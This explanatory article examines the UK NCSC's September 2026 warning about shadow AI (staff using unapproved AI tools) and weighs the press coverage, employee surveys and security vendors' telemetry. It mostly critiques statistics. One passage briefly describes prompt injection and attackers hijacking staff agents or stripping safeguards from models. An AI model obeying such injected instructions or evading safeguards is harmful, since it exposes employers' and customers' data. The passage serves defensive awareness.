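# The UK National Cyber Security Centre's 2026 warning about unapproved AI tools at work

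## What the NCSC said on 7 September 2026

Shadow AI is AI that people use for work outside the systems and processes their organisation has approved. On 7 September 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a blog post, "The hidden risks of shadow AI", warning that staff who use unapproved tools can expose company data and create risks that employers will struggle to see. The NCSC advised employers to reduce the practice, since they cannot expect to end it.

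The NCSC belongs to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The government established it to advise the public and private sectors on cyber security, according to GRIP's *NCSC urges caution over the embrace of Large Language Models*, and advice is what the September post contains. The NCSC does not regulate. It cannot fine a company whose staff paste things into chatbots, and a company that ignores the post breaks no law by ignoring it. (What the staff do with the data may well break data protection law, but that is a matter for the Information Commissioner's Office.)

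A sales manager who has to sort a list of 400 customers before a meeting might find the company's software too slow and paste the list into a chatbot on a personal account, which sorts it in a minute. In TechRadar's *Shadow AI and agents like OpenClaw are hijacking corporate data too easily*, an employee of the firm Resilience describes a similar case and points out that the company has no audit trail of the transfer and often nobody knows it happened.

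The chatbot here is a consumer AI service because the manager used it through a personal account, free or paid, under terms that the manager accepted but the employer did not. The same chatbot would be an approved tool if the employer had assessed it and allowed it for work, usually under a business contract, so the distinction depends more on accounts and contracts than on products. Shadow AI is one form of shadow IT, which covers any device, software or online service that people use for work without the organisation's knowledge or management. Professional Security notes that shadow IT is also called "grey IT". The NCSC's *Shadow IT* guidance gives an older example, company files kept in an employee's personal cloud storage, and adds that malice is rarely the cause.

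Under the NCSC's definition, an employer can have shadow AI without anyone breaking a rule. An employer that has never considered AI has shadow AI as soon as one person uses a chatbot for work, as does an employer whose staff use chatbots despite a ban. A data leak through a tool the employer approved does not count as shadow AI, however serious the leak.

A blog post is a lighter kind of document than the NCSC's formal guidance. The two sometimes come as a pair: Simon B (2023), in *Spotlight on shadow IT*, a blog post by one of the agency's security researchers, introduced readers to separate guidance on that subject. The NCSC also publishes intelligence assessments, such as the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which came out in May 2025. Its assessment staff combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. The September post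 seems to be nothing so elaborate. The press reported one statistic in it, which came from Microsoft, and a pointer to guidance on AI agents that the NCSC had published with international partners. Heaton (2026), in *Your policy is why they went around you*, adds that the NCSC labelled the post for security professionals and large organisations. (Carl Heaton writes for Steelwise, a Sheffield consultancy that sells help with this problem.)

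The following quotations from the post are as printed by the trade press and consultants, with the longest coming from ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know*.

### The claims

The NCSC began by saying that AI can help people finish tasks faster, make better decisions, save money and get more done. But it said employers' policies have not always kept pace with staff who are working out how to use AI. As a result, staff find their own tools, which exposes the employer to risks that the NCSC called "hard to identify".

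The NCSC cited a figure of 71% as a sign that shadow AI is widespread. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, the figure came from Microsoft research and was the share of UK employees who had used AI tools their employer had not approved. The research concerned unapproved *consumer* AI tools, a detail that ITPro kept and several other outlets dropped. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells AI assistants to employers. The figure includes people who tried a tool only once, and it does not measure how many users entered sensitive information.

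The NCSC wrote that staff who put confidential material into a consumer AI service "will likely reduce" their employer's visibility of it and control over it. Unless specific privacy controls are in place, it said, the provider may store the information, retain it or use it to improve the service, outside the employer's security and governance arrangements. The loss of visibility and control follows almost by definition. Once a customer list is in a manager's personal account, the employer does not know it is there and has no account of its own from which to delete it. What the provider does with the list depends on the service and its settings, and the NCSC said only what the provider "may" do. The agency was already telling chatbot users in 2023 to learn the terms of use and be very careful with sensitive information, Computer Weekly reported.

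The NCSC also said that giving shadow AI access to company or customer data likely increases the risk of data breaches, of losing intellectual property and of failing to meet regulatory requirements. In the sales manager's case, a breach would occur if someone broke into the personal account or the provider's systems and took the list. The employer could fail to meet regulatory requirements even without an attack, because customers' names are personal data and it has duties over where they go. Intellectual property would be at risk if the manager had pasted in a product design. These harms are plausible, but none of the press accounts mentions an incident or a breach statistic in the post, and the NCSC, as reported, did not say how much the risk increases. Its claim would be true whether the yearly chance of a breach rose from 1% to 1.1% or rose tenfold.

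The NCSC also discussed AI agents, which can read email, run code or change files as well as answer questions. To do this, an agent needs privileges, which are permissions to use particular data and services or take particular actions. If the sales manager connects an agent to the work mailbox and the customer database, the agent can do roughly what the manager can do there. Agents are also complex software, and the NCSC warned that they could contain critical vulnerabilities. An attacker who exploits a vulnerability gains the agent's data, services and privileges, so the damage depends heavily on how much access the agent was given.

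The NCSC had been firmer about this in its 2025 assessment, where it wrote that attackers will "almost certainly" exploit the growing connections between AI and company systems. It listed techniques that already worked, including prompt injection, in which the AI follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as an email or a web page. The NCSC's judgement covered AI systems in general, whether or not an employer had approved them. An approved agent can have the same flaw as an unapproved one, but nobody in the security team knows to patch the unapproved agent, cut back its access or watch what it does.

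The post also made a more specific prediction, that attackers are highly likely to use agents with looser guardrails to exploit vulnerabilities or misconfigurations in the wider corporate IT system. The wording leaves unclear whose agents these are. Since the subject is shadow AI, it probably refers to the staff's own agents, which an attacker has taken over and uses to reach other systems. It could also refer to agents that attackers run themselves with the safety limits removed. The 2025 assessment makes a similar forecast, that skilled criminals will highly likely focus on getting around the safeguards on available AI models. On this second reading, the prediction may well be right, but it has little to do with what employees install, because an employer with no shadow AI would face the same attack.

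Finally, the NCSC forecast that where security policies "cannot meet business needs", organisations are likely to keep seeing staff adopt new AI services before anyone has had time to assess them and provide approved alternatives. It expected the trend to strengthen as AI gets cheaper and easier to obtain. Heaton considers the sentence about policies the most important in the post, and takes it to mean that people go around the policy because it stops them from working as fast as their employer now expects. That is a fair reading, but the sentence is conditional, and the NCSC did not write that every case of shadow AI begins with a bad policy. Elsewhere in the post it suggested that habit is also a cause, since it may feel natural to stick with the AI service one knows from home. A better approved tool should help a good deal if the company's existing tools are inadequate, but staff who simply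 like what they are used to could ignore even an excellent one.

### "Likely" and "highly likely"

These words recur through the post, and in British government they can have a technical meaning. UK intelligence analysts work to standards set by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), and one of those standards is a "probability yardstick" that ties each term to a range of percentages. The ranges, from PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), are approximate:

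| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

PHIA explains that analysts use the yardstick's words rather than its numbers because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a bare "55%" would look more precise than it is. The yardstick is there so that readers understand "likely" the way the analyst meant it. Analysts separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low to show how sound the basis for the judgement is.

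It is unclear whether the NCSC meant its September post in this sense. None of the press accounts that quote the post mentions the yardstick or a confidence rating. In its 2025 assessment, by contrast, the NCSC set out the scale near the start and stated that its assessment staff use it for every assessment, judgement or prediction. Under PHIA's common standards, analysts should also explain any other probability language they choose. But those rules are for intelligence analysis, and a blog post giving security advice may not count as that.

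The wording also offers some evidence that the NCSC was not using the yardstick. Heaton reports the NCSC's view that shadow AI is "unlikely to disappear completely". On the yardstick, "unlikely" would mean roughly a one in three chance of that happening, which surely nobody at the NCSC believes. The word could be Heaton's own, though, in which case it shows nothing. The claim about what providers do with data uses "may", which is not on the yardstick. PHIA warns analysts against sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because they imply a judgement without making clear what it is.

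The ranges therefore seem a reasonable guide to how people at the NCSC tend to use these words, but it seems a mistake to report that the agency put the chance of anything in the post at 80% to 90%. Even with the percentages attached, the prediction about attackers would be difficult to check, because the reported wording includes no date and no number of attacks. LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI* reports a more exact NCSC warning from November 2026, that AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical national infrastructure by 2028. In 2029 people will be able to check whether that happened.

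### The advice

The NCSC told organisations to write policies that reflect how people really work, and to aim to reduce the risk without assuming they can eliminate it, which is also its position on shadow IT more broadly. By Heaton's account, its first recommendation was a positive cyber security culture, in which staff feel able to raise security issues openly. The rest of the advice depends on this, since "you cannot manage what you do not know," as the NCSC put it. If the sales manager can say "I've been using a chatbot for the customer lists" without getting into trouble, the security team learns that the tool is in use and why, and can offer a secure alternative that does the same job.

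The NCSC said it was not recommending that individuals stop using AI. It asked them to think carefully about which AI app or service they are using for a work task before they share data with it. It added that an unapproved system "can present real problems for your employer".

In remarks printed by Infosecurity Magazine, David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said that many people benefit from AI at work and that employers rightly support them, but that IT security teams "should not assume they are seeing the full picture". Chismon also gave a practical reason for the emphasis on culture. Organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools", Chismon said, so they need open dialogue about the tools staff might want to use and clear guardrails that show what secure use looks like.

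Blocking unapproved AI tools is a reasonable idea, and companies already own software for it. A cloud access security broker (CASB) detects which online services staff use and applies the organisation's rules to them. Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects data leaving the organisation and can warn the user, record the event or stop the transfer. The Resilience employee writing for TechRadar says CASBs, discovery tools and better approved alternatives brought shadow IT under control at most organisations. Chismon's objection is that blocking is incomplete, which still leaves a use for these products. A company can block the twenty best-known chatbots, but it cannot keep up with every new one or with AI features added to software it has already allowed.

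Chismon also sees a use for agents in cyber defence. In separate remarks the same month, published in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he urged security teams to identify the lowest-risk defensive actions with a view to automating them, and warned that AI-enabled attacks may otherwise outpace AI-enabled defence.

### How the press told it

ITPro's headline described the NCSC as "calling for a crackdown on shadow AI", and the article repeated that enterprises needed to "crack down on unapproved use". The word "crackdown" does not appear in any passage that ITPro or the other outlets quote from the post. ITPro has some basis for using it, since the NCSC wants less unapproved use and Chismon wants clear guardrails. The same article quotes the NCSC as not recommending that individuals stop using AI. This is compatible with a crackdown, since an employer could strictly limit personal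 chatbot accounts while giving everyone an approved one. The word fits much worse with the advice to organisations, because the NCSC wants employers to hear about the AI tools their staff use, and staff will not tell them much after a crackdown is announced.

ITPro also made the post sound stronger in smaller ways. It called the post a "briefing document" and "guidance". The NCSC wrote that a provider may store or reuse information, but ITPro wrote that there was a "strong chance" it might. ITPro also presented the 71% figure as evidence that unapproved use is "on the rise", which a single survey cannot show.

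Other outlets came closer to what the NCSC said. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* reported that the NCSC wanted organisations to "tackle" shadow AI, and explained that simply banning the tools is unlikely to work. Jamie Akhtar, chief executive of the security company CyberSmart, said much the same to Professional Security, and suggested that small firms without a security team bring in a managed service provider. That may be sensible, but it is also advice one would expect from a security company.

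The 71% figure from Microsoft's survey was the most widely repeated, but some articles left out its source. SC Magazine UK's *UK's NCSC warns of security risks from unapproved AI tools*, a summary of the Infosecurity Magazine story, gives the figure without mentioning Microsoft, so a reader could easily mistake it for the government's own finding. The Saudi newspaper Okaz put it in a subheading and attributed it only to "research". These articles all rely on the same survey, so the repetition is not additional evidence for the figure.

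Mondaq's *Shadow AI*, a later piece for human resources teams, is more careful on this point, saying that employees "reported" using unapproved tools. But it also says the NCSC emphasised that organisations which encourage open communication are "much less likely" to see employees turn to shadow AI. In the other accounts, the NCSC recommends openness for a more modest reason, that it helps employers find out what is going on and respond to it.

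## Surveys of employees

The NCSC's 71% figure comes from a survey that Microsoft commissioned from the British market research company Censuswide, which questioned 2,003 UK employees aged 18 and over in October 2025. The sample had to include at least 100 people from each of four sectors (financial services, retail and consumer goods, education, and health and social care), at least 500 from businesses with 250 or more employees, and at least 500 from public sector organisations.

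Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reported that 71% of the employees surveyed had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and that 51% of all respondents did so every week.

Respondents had used consumer AI assistants to draft and answer workplace messages (49%), to draft materials such as reports and presentations (40%) and for finance-related tasks (22%). Microsoft does not make clear whether these are percentages of all respondents or only of those who had used unapproved tools. Depending on which it is, either more than one in five respondents or about one in six had used consumer assistants for finance-related tasks.

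Workers' reasons for using these tools included being used to them in their personal life (41%) and their company not providing an approved option (28%). Euronews (2025) reported the 41% as a share of the workers who had used unapproved tools, which seems right, since only they would have a reason to give. These answers are relevant to the NCSC's forecast about policies that cannot meet business needs. Most users did not cite the lack of an approved tool, but an approved tool can still be inadequate. In a US survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs.

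Only 32% of Microsoft's respondents were concerned about the privacy of company or customer data entered into consumer AI tools, and only 29% about the security of their organisation's IT systems. Microsoft calls this worryingly low. It may be, but the right amount of concern depends on what people type. Pasting in payroll data is much riskier than asking a chatbot to soften an email. The question format could also have affected the result, because people often tick fewer worries on a list than they would agree to if asked about each one directly. Microsoft's announcement does not include the wording of any question.

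### How far to trust the 71%

The usual margin of error for a survey result is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave the answer and n is the number of people asked. For 71% of 2,003 people, that is about two percentage points. If Censuswide had drawn its sample at random from all UK employees, the true figure would very probably lie between 69% and 73%.

But the formula accounts only for chance variation in who was sampled. Market research companies usually recruit from panels of people who have signed up to answer online questionnaires, often for a small reward. Microsoft does not say how Censuswide found its respondents or whether it weighted the answers. People on such panels are plausibly more at ease with chatbots than the average care worker or bus driver. If so, the result is too high, and surveying more of them would reduce the margin of error without correcting the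 bias.

The minimum numbers of respondents from certain groups are a lesser worry. If a group made up 25% of the sample but only 18% of the workforce, and its members were 20 percentage points less likely than everyone else to use unapproved tools, the unweighted overall figure would be 1.4 points too low.

A better test is to compare the 71% with surveys of how many workers use AI at all, because the share using unapproved tools cannot be higher. In YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI*, 32% of workers said they used AI for their current job and a further 6% said they had done so previously. Even if all of them had used an unapproved tool, the total would be 38%, just over half of Microsoft's figure. KPMG (2025), in a study with the University of Melbourne, reported that 65% of 617 UK workers said they intentionally used AI at work. Those interviews took place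 between November 2024 and January 2025, and use has probably grown since. A true figure of 71% in October 2025 is therefore possible, but it would require nearly every worker who used AI to have used an unapproved tool at some point.

YouGov also uses an online panel, so panels alone cannot explain the gap between 38% and 71%. Wording might explain much of it. Workplace Insight's *Most people now use unapproved AI tools despite security and privacy risks* describes the 71% as people who "have used or tried" the tools. Someone who once asked ChatGPT for a synonym at work has tried a consumer AI tool there, but might well tell YouGov that they do not use AI for their job.

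The official statistics from 2026 do not separate approved from unapproved AI use, so they cannot show how common unapproved use is. *AI adoption rises in UK without widespread job losses* (Mitchell, 2026) reported official data in which just over 41% of people said they used AI at work or in education. This is lower than the 71% figure, but the share among workers would be higher than 41% if "people" includes those who neither work nor study.

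The ONS, the UK's official statistics agency, also surveys employers. In its June 2026 survey, 15% of businesses with ten or more employees said that more than half of their staff used AI in their daily work. Employers can only report the use they know about. Larger businesses were much more likely to say they were unsure, which the ONS suggests may be because they find AI use harder to assess. The ONS treats the results as early indications. Mitchell gives 35% as the share of businesses of this size that have adopted AI. The difference between that and the 41% of people does not measure shadow AI, because one is a share of firms and the other a share of people.

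Microsoft has a commercial interest in a high figure for unapproved use, because it helps the company sell approved tools. Its announcement quotes Darren Hardman, who runs Microsoft in the UK and Ireland, saying that "only enterprise-grade AI delivers the functionality that employees want". This interest does not make the figure false, but it is a reason to want to see the questionnaire.

The announcement's estimate of total time saved also calls for caution. Microsoft reports that workplace users of AI assistants save an average of 7.75 hours a week, and Chris Brauer of Goldsmiths, University of London, estimates that this equates to 12.1 billion hours a year across the economy. To reach that total, about 30 million people, roughly the number of employees in the UK, would have to save that much time in all 52 weeks. On its face, the estimate applies the average saving among AI users to nearly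 every employee in the country. Microsoft offers further details of the method on request, which may explain the discrepancy.

### Unapproved and forbidden

If a company of 100 people has no policy on AI and 60 of them use chatbots for work, all 60 could truthfully tell a researcher that they have used AI tools their employer has not approved, and also that they have not broken their employer's rules on AI. The NCSC's definition of shadow AI counts these people, which is sensible for security purposes because the data leaves the company whether or not a rule forbids it. But readers could easily take a headline about 71% of staff using "unapproved" tools to mean that 71% are disobeying their employer.

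Many employers lack a clear AI policy. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the University of Melbourne and KPMG study of 47 countries that supplied the UK figure of 65%, found that 41% of employees reported a policy or guidance on using generative AI at work, while 6% reported a ban. Another 34% said there was no policy, and 19% did not know. KPMG reported that in the UK part of the study, 59% of workers whose organisation used AI said it had policies and practices on responsible use.

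The Melbourne researchers found that 56% of employees who use AI had used it at work without knowing whether they were allowed to, a figure that includes people who had done so only rarely. It is hard to know how these employees would answer a question about "unapproved" tools, since some would count any tool they hadn't been told they could use, and others would count only tools they had been told not to use.

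YouGov found that only 25% of British workers who use AI say they do so because their employers make them. That is about 8% of all workers, while another 24% use AI for other reasons. The 24% may include people using approved tools, since an employer might provide an assistant without requiring staff to use it, so the figure does not measure shadow AI or disobedience. Copilot, which Microsoft sells to employers, was the most common tool, used by 58% of AI users.

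In the US survey in the Journal of Accountancy, 57% of the employees who used unapproved tools said their direct manager knew about it and supported it. The tools were unapproved in the sense that the company had never assessed them, but it would be odd to say these employees were hiding their use from their employer.

### Surveys with other definitions

The lowest of the well-known figures comes from 1Password, which sells password and access management software. Its report *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025) surveyed 5,200 desk-based knowledge workers online in the US, Canada, the UK, Germany, France and Singapore. It found that 27% of employees had used AI-based applications that their company had not purchased or approved, which 1Password promoted as "one in four". The figure for the UK alone was 28%. More than a third of the sample, 1,901 people, worked in IT or security.

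In November 2025, Sapio Research surveyed 2,000 employees for BlackFog, which sells software to stop data leaving companies. Half were in the UK and half in the US, and all worked at companies with more than 500 staff. BlackFog (2026) reported that 86% used AI for work at least weekly and 49% used AI tools their employer had not sanctioned. In the survey, 33% of employees said they had shared research or data sets with unsanctioned tools, 27% had shared employee data such as names or pay, and 23% had shared financial statements or sales data.

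BlackFog also found that 34% of respondents used free versions of tools their company had approved. A free version used on a personal account is still a consumer AI service, but an employee who uses it could reasonably tell a researcher that the company approves of the tool. If many did, the 49% figure undercounts shadow AI as the NCSC defines it.

UpGuard, which sells a tool for monitoring staff use of AI, published the highest figure. Its *The State of Shadow AI* reports that 81% of employees and 88% of security leaders use unapproved AI tools, though its press release gives 90% for security leaders. UpGuard (2025) says it surveyed 1,020 employees in the US and UK in July and August 2025 through Prolific, a website where people take part in online studies for pay. The security leaders came from a different supplier, and none of them were in the UK.

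CIO Dive reports that half of the workers UpGuard surveyed used unapproved tools regularly and that under 20% used only approved ones. That group and the 81% who used unapproved tools make up nearly the whole sample, which leaves almost nobody who uses no AI at work. In YouGov's survey, most British workers used none. Either UpGuard left non-users out, or it counted them with the approved users, or hardly any of Prolific's members are non-users.

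The Melbourne researchers asked employees who use AI at work how they get it. Free, publicly available tools were used by 70%, and tools from their employer by 42% (people could choose more than one answer). Since 27% of all employees said they never use AI at work, about half of the whole workforce uses free public tools. This does not measure shadow AI exactly, because the question did not ask directly about approval, and an employer can permit a free public tool. KPMG, which helped pay for the study, sells advice on AI, but the university's involvement and the published methods make this one of the better sources. The researchers tested the questionnaire before using it and removed inattentive respondents.

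Several smaller or less documented surveys fall in between:

- SThree, a recruitment company, found that 39% of its UK respondents depended on unauthorised AI tools to speed up tasks, TechRound reported.
- Ivanti, a software company, found that almost half of office workers used AI tools their employer did not provide, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says 71% of workers have used unapproved AI tools at work*.
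- A US survey in WICPA's *Survey* (2025) gave 59% of employees overall and 93% of executives and senior managers. The last group is a strange one to call unapproved, since some of them presumably have the authority to approve things.
- The careers website Resume Now found that 76% of 1,020 employees had used "personally sourced" AI tools for work, as HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reported in 2026.
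- Butler (2026), in *Shadow AI in government*, an article for Thomson Reuters, reported 27% among government professionals.
- General Assembly, which sells AI training, surveyed 269 data professionals in the US and UK. IT Brief UK's *Unapproved AI tools widely used by data professionals* (2026) gives the result as four in ten, but that is a share of the 79% who used AI.

| Source | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
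|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | 5,200 desk-based workers, six countries, 2025 | Had used AI applications their company had not purchased or approved | 27% |
| Butler | Government professionals | Use AI tools their organisation has not sanctioned | 27% |
| TechRound | SThree's UK respondents | Depend on unauthorised AI tools to speed up tasks | 39% |
| IT Brief UK | 269 data professionals, US and UK | Use unapproved tools | 40% of AI users, or 32% of everyone |
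| BlackFog | 2,000 staff of large UK and US companies, November 2025 | Use AI tools their employer has not sanctioned | 49% |
| ITPro | Ivanti's office workers | Use AI tools their employer does not provide | Almost half |
| WICPA | Over 1,000 US employees | Use AI tools their company has not formally approved | 59% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Employees in 47 countries | Use free public AI tools for work | 70% of AI users, or about 51% of everyone |
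| Microsoft | 2,003 UK employees, October 2025 | Had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71%, with 51% weekly |
| HRD | 1,020 employees, May 2026 | Had used personally sourced AI tools for work | 76% |
| UpGuard | 1,020 US and UK employees, July to August 2025 | Use unapproved AI tools | 81%, with half regularly |

### Why the figures run from a quarter to over four fifths

Differences between countries explain little of the spread. 1Password's UK figure is within a point of its overall figure, while Microsoft's UK figure is two and a half times 1Password's. Growth over time does not explain the spread either, since 1Password, UpGuard and Microsoft all published in 2025.

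The highest figures seem to be high largely because they include many occasional users. Microsoft's figure falls from 71% to 51% when limited to weekly use, and UpGuard's falls from 81% to about half when limited to regular use. Both reduced figures are close to BlackFog's 49%, although the samples are so different that the agreement may be partly luck.

The description of the tool probably matters more for the lowest figures. 1Password asked about "applications" that the company had not "purchased or approved", and respondents may not think of a chatbot in a browser tab as an application. 1Password makes a similar point about its figure for apps that staff download without permission, which it calls almost certainly an undercount because people forget about tools that run in the browser. In addition, 30% of its respondents said their company encouraged them to experiment with generative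 AI for any task, so they could use several chatbots and honestly report that none was unapproved. The Resume Now survey's phrase, "personally sourced", has the opposite effect, because it includes tools that people found for themselves even if their employer is happy with them.

Results can also depend heavily on whether the percentage is of all workers or only of those who use AI. General Assembly's 40% falls to 32% when data professionals who do not use AI are included, and the Melbourne figure drops by about 19 points for the same reason. The effect is largest where few people use AI. If 32% of workers use AI, as YouGov found, and 70% of those users have unapproved tools, then 22% of the workforce has them.

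Survey results also depend on who answers. Desk workers have more use for a chatbot than people who drive vans or stack shelves, and a sample from Prolific consists of people who do paid tasks online. Large companies are more likely to have a formal approval process that staff can bypass, but also more likely to be able to afford an approved tool. It is unclear which effect is stronger.

Dishonest answers probably lower all the figures. A third of more than 1,500 British workers polled said they did not tell bosses or senior colleagues that they use AI, according to HRreview's *UK workers ‘hide AI use and fear its social implications’*. The Melbourne researchers thought inappropriate use might be higher than people admitted, even though their survey was anonymous and people may be more honest in such a survey than with their boss.

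Commercial interest does not readily explain the high figures, since 1Password has a similar interest and published one of the lowest. A security company could use either 27% or 81% to promote its products. The commercial interest shows more in the wording. UpGuard, for example, describes staff as "actively bypassing corporate governance" based on a question about unapproved tools.

Almost any of these figures would have supported the NCSC's suggestion that shadow AI is widespread. At 28%, a company with 1,000 desk workers would have 280 who have used AI tools it did not approve. But 71% is probably too high for the whole UK workforce, given how many workers tell other researchers that they do not use AI at all. The share who use unapproved tools with any regularity seems more likely to be between a quarter and a half. The share who knowingly defy a ban is probably far smaller, since only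 6% of employees in the Melbourne study said their employer had one.

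## Network and account records

Surveys record only what employees remember and are willing to admit. Security companies and AI providers can measure AI use more directly from web traffic, browsers, work computers and accounts, but each method covers only part of it.

### How the measurements work

Many employers send the web traffic of work computers through a gateway, which decrypts it, identifies the service and often the account, and applies the employer's rules before letting it continue. Netskope sells such a gateway, and its 2026 Cloud and Threat Report uses anonymised customer data from October 2024 to October 2025. A gateway can also record connections from programs other than browsers. Netskope found that 70% of organisations connected to the address that software uses to reach OpenAI's models, which is separate from the ChatGPT website. The gateway does not record an employee's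 use of a chatbot on a phone over the mobile network.

A browser extension can read what someone types into a chatbot and check which account they signed in with. Harmonic Security collects its data this way, and LayerX also measures use in the browser. This method misses desktop programs, and that gap is growing. Cyberhaven combines a browser extension with software installed on the computer, so it can follow data as people copy, paste and upload it, and can record which AI programs they run. In a six-month update to its annual report, Cyberhaven counted 43% more users of three desktop AI apps in June 2026 than in January. Such apps can read files on the computer and take actions there.

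AI providers' own usage logs include messages from phones and home computers, which fills the largest gap in the security companies' data. But a provider generally does not know whether a user's employer has approved the tool, and has to infer from the text whether a message is about work. Each provider also has logs only for its own service.

Login records are less useful for finding unapproved AI tools. Okta tracks more than 100 AI products through its single sign-on service, which lets staff reach many tools with one work login. Employers usually know about the tools they have connected to the work login, so these records mostly measure approved use.

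AI features inside other software are hard to detect with any of these methods. Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations*, an article on Netskope's European data, reports that roughly 95% of users use applications with built-in AI features. If the sales manager clicks "summarise" in the customer database, a gateway may record only a visit to a database that the employer approved years ago.

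The security companies also can't say much about personal devices. Cloud Wars relays an account by Kirstie Tiernan, a board member at the accountancy firm BDO, of a client meeting where many employees brought two laptops, one from the company and one of their own for running AI. Harmonic Security warns that blocking personal accounts drives people to personal devices and mobile hotspots. This is plausible, but data from browsers that employers monitor cannot show how often it happens.

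### The share on personal accounts

Netskope's data shows the clearest trend. Over its study period, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share using accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%. The figures add up to more than 100% because some people used both (4% at the start and 9% at the end). In Europe, personal account use fell from 79% to 43% and managed account use rose from 28% to 72%, according to Help Net Security.

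The share of AI users on personal accounts falls as employers provide business ones, but the number of people using personal accounts has probably risen. Netskope also found that the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled, and that they now make up 15% of staff in a given month. If there were 5 AI users per 100 staff at the start and 15 at the end, then about 4 used personal accounts at the start and 7 at the end. This estimate is rough because it combines averages that Netskope may have calculated in different ways.

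The growth in people who use both business and personal accounts is about what one would expect from more people having business accounts. At the start, 4 of every 25 people with a business account (16%) also used a personal one, and at the end 9 of every 62 did (about 15%). Most people with a business account do not appear to use a personal one as well, at least on the work network. Netskope treats the growth as a sign that business tools still lack the convenience or features that users want, and that may be true.

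The *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026) by LayerX, which sells browser security software, counted conversations rather than people. It found that 47% of workplace AI conversations ran through personal identities. The figure was 62% for ChatGPT, 61% for Claude and only 9% for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which employers buy along with their office software. Of the conversations under corporate identities, such as work email addresses, 14% used a personal licence, so about 55% of all conversations took place outside business licences. The security company Akamai has since bought LayerX, and Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) repeats the 47% figure, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

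Cyberhaven, which sells software that tracks company data, gives lower figures for some services in its *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026), which covers 222 companies in 2025. Personal accounts made up 32% of usage for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 58% for Claude and 61% for Perplexity. The report's summary restates this as "one-third of employees" using AI tools from personal accounts. That can hardly be right, because only 33% of employees in the median company used AI tools at all, so nearly every one of them would have needed a personal account.

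| Source | What the percentage is a share of | On personal accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Netskope, to October 2025 | People who use AI apps | 47%, down from 78% |
| Help Net Security, on Netskope's European data | People who use AI apps | 43%, down from 79% |
| LayerX, 2026 report | AI conversations | 47% |
| Cyberhaven, 2025 | Usage of each service | 25% (Gemini) to 61% (Perplexity) |

The different units may not fully explain the large gap between LayerX's 62% for ChatGPT and Cyberhaven's 32%. Each sample consists of a security company's customers, and a few large customers that have bought ChatGPT business accounts for all their staff could change either figure substantially.

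A personal account is also an imperfect sign of shadow AI. An employer may allow staff to use one. An employee might also sign up for an unassessed tool with a work address, which is still shadow AI even though the account looks corporate. And some use of personal accounts at work is unrelated to the job. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, classed just over 2% of prompts as informal exchange or entertainment, but OpenAI's logs show that people use consumer chatbots very differently.

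### Work on consumer ChatGPT accounts

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer ChatGPT accounts between May 2024 and June 2025 and took one message from each. A language model classified the messages so no researcher had to read them. The sample excluded business accounts, people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, and deleted conversations. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which sells both consumer and business accounts.

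Work messages sent through consumer accounts more than tripled, from 213 million a day in June 2024 to 716 million a day in June 2025. Their share of all messages on those accounts fell from 47% to 27% because other messages grew even faster, from 238 million a day to 1.9 billion. The lower share is therefore not a sign that people had moved their work to business accounts.

OpenAI has continued the series under the name Signals. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that the work share kept declining through December 2025, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) described the first quarter of 2026 as in line with past trends. The size of the work share is less certain than its direction. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) quotes a global work share of 37.3% from Signals, which does not fit a steady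 decline from 27% unless OpenAI has changed how it samples or classifies messages. The share also depends heavily on what counts as work. Ma and colleagues found that most of the Australian conversations they studied were work-related, but they counted academic activity as work.

These work messages are not necessarily shadow AI, since a self-employed plumber who drafts invoices with ChatGPT, for example, has no employer to ask. But some people clearly use individual accounts for work even though they also have a business one. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), another OpenAI study, analysed more than 800,000 work messages from individual accounts in the US whose users had given their occupations when signing up for ChatGPT Business. The study was about which tasks people do, and it does not show what share of business customers also use individual accounts for work or whether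 their employers mind.

### What staff paste and upload

The security companies' estimates of how often staff give AI tools sensitive data range from under 3% to almost 40%, largely because the companies count different things.

Harmonic Security, which sells software that monitors AI use, has the largest published count of prompts. Its *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026) covers 22.5 million prompts and file uploads to 665 tools at organisations in the US and UK. The company detected sensitive data 579,113 times, equivalent to 2.6% of the prompts and uploads. LayerX found sensitive data in 6.5% of conversations, but these averaged about five prompts each, so its rate per prompt could be as low as 1.3%, which is closer to Harmonic Security's figure.

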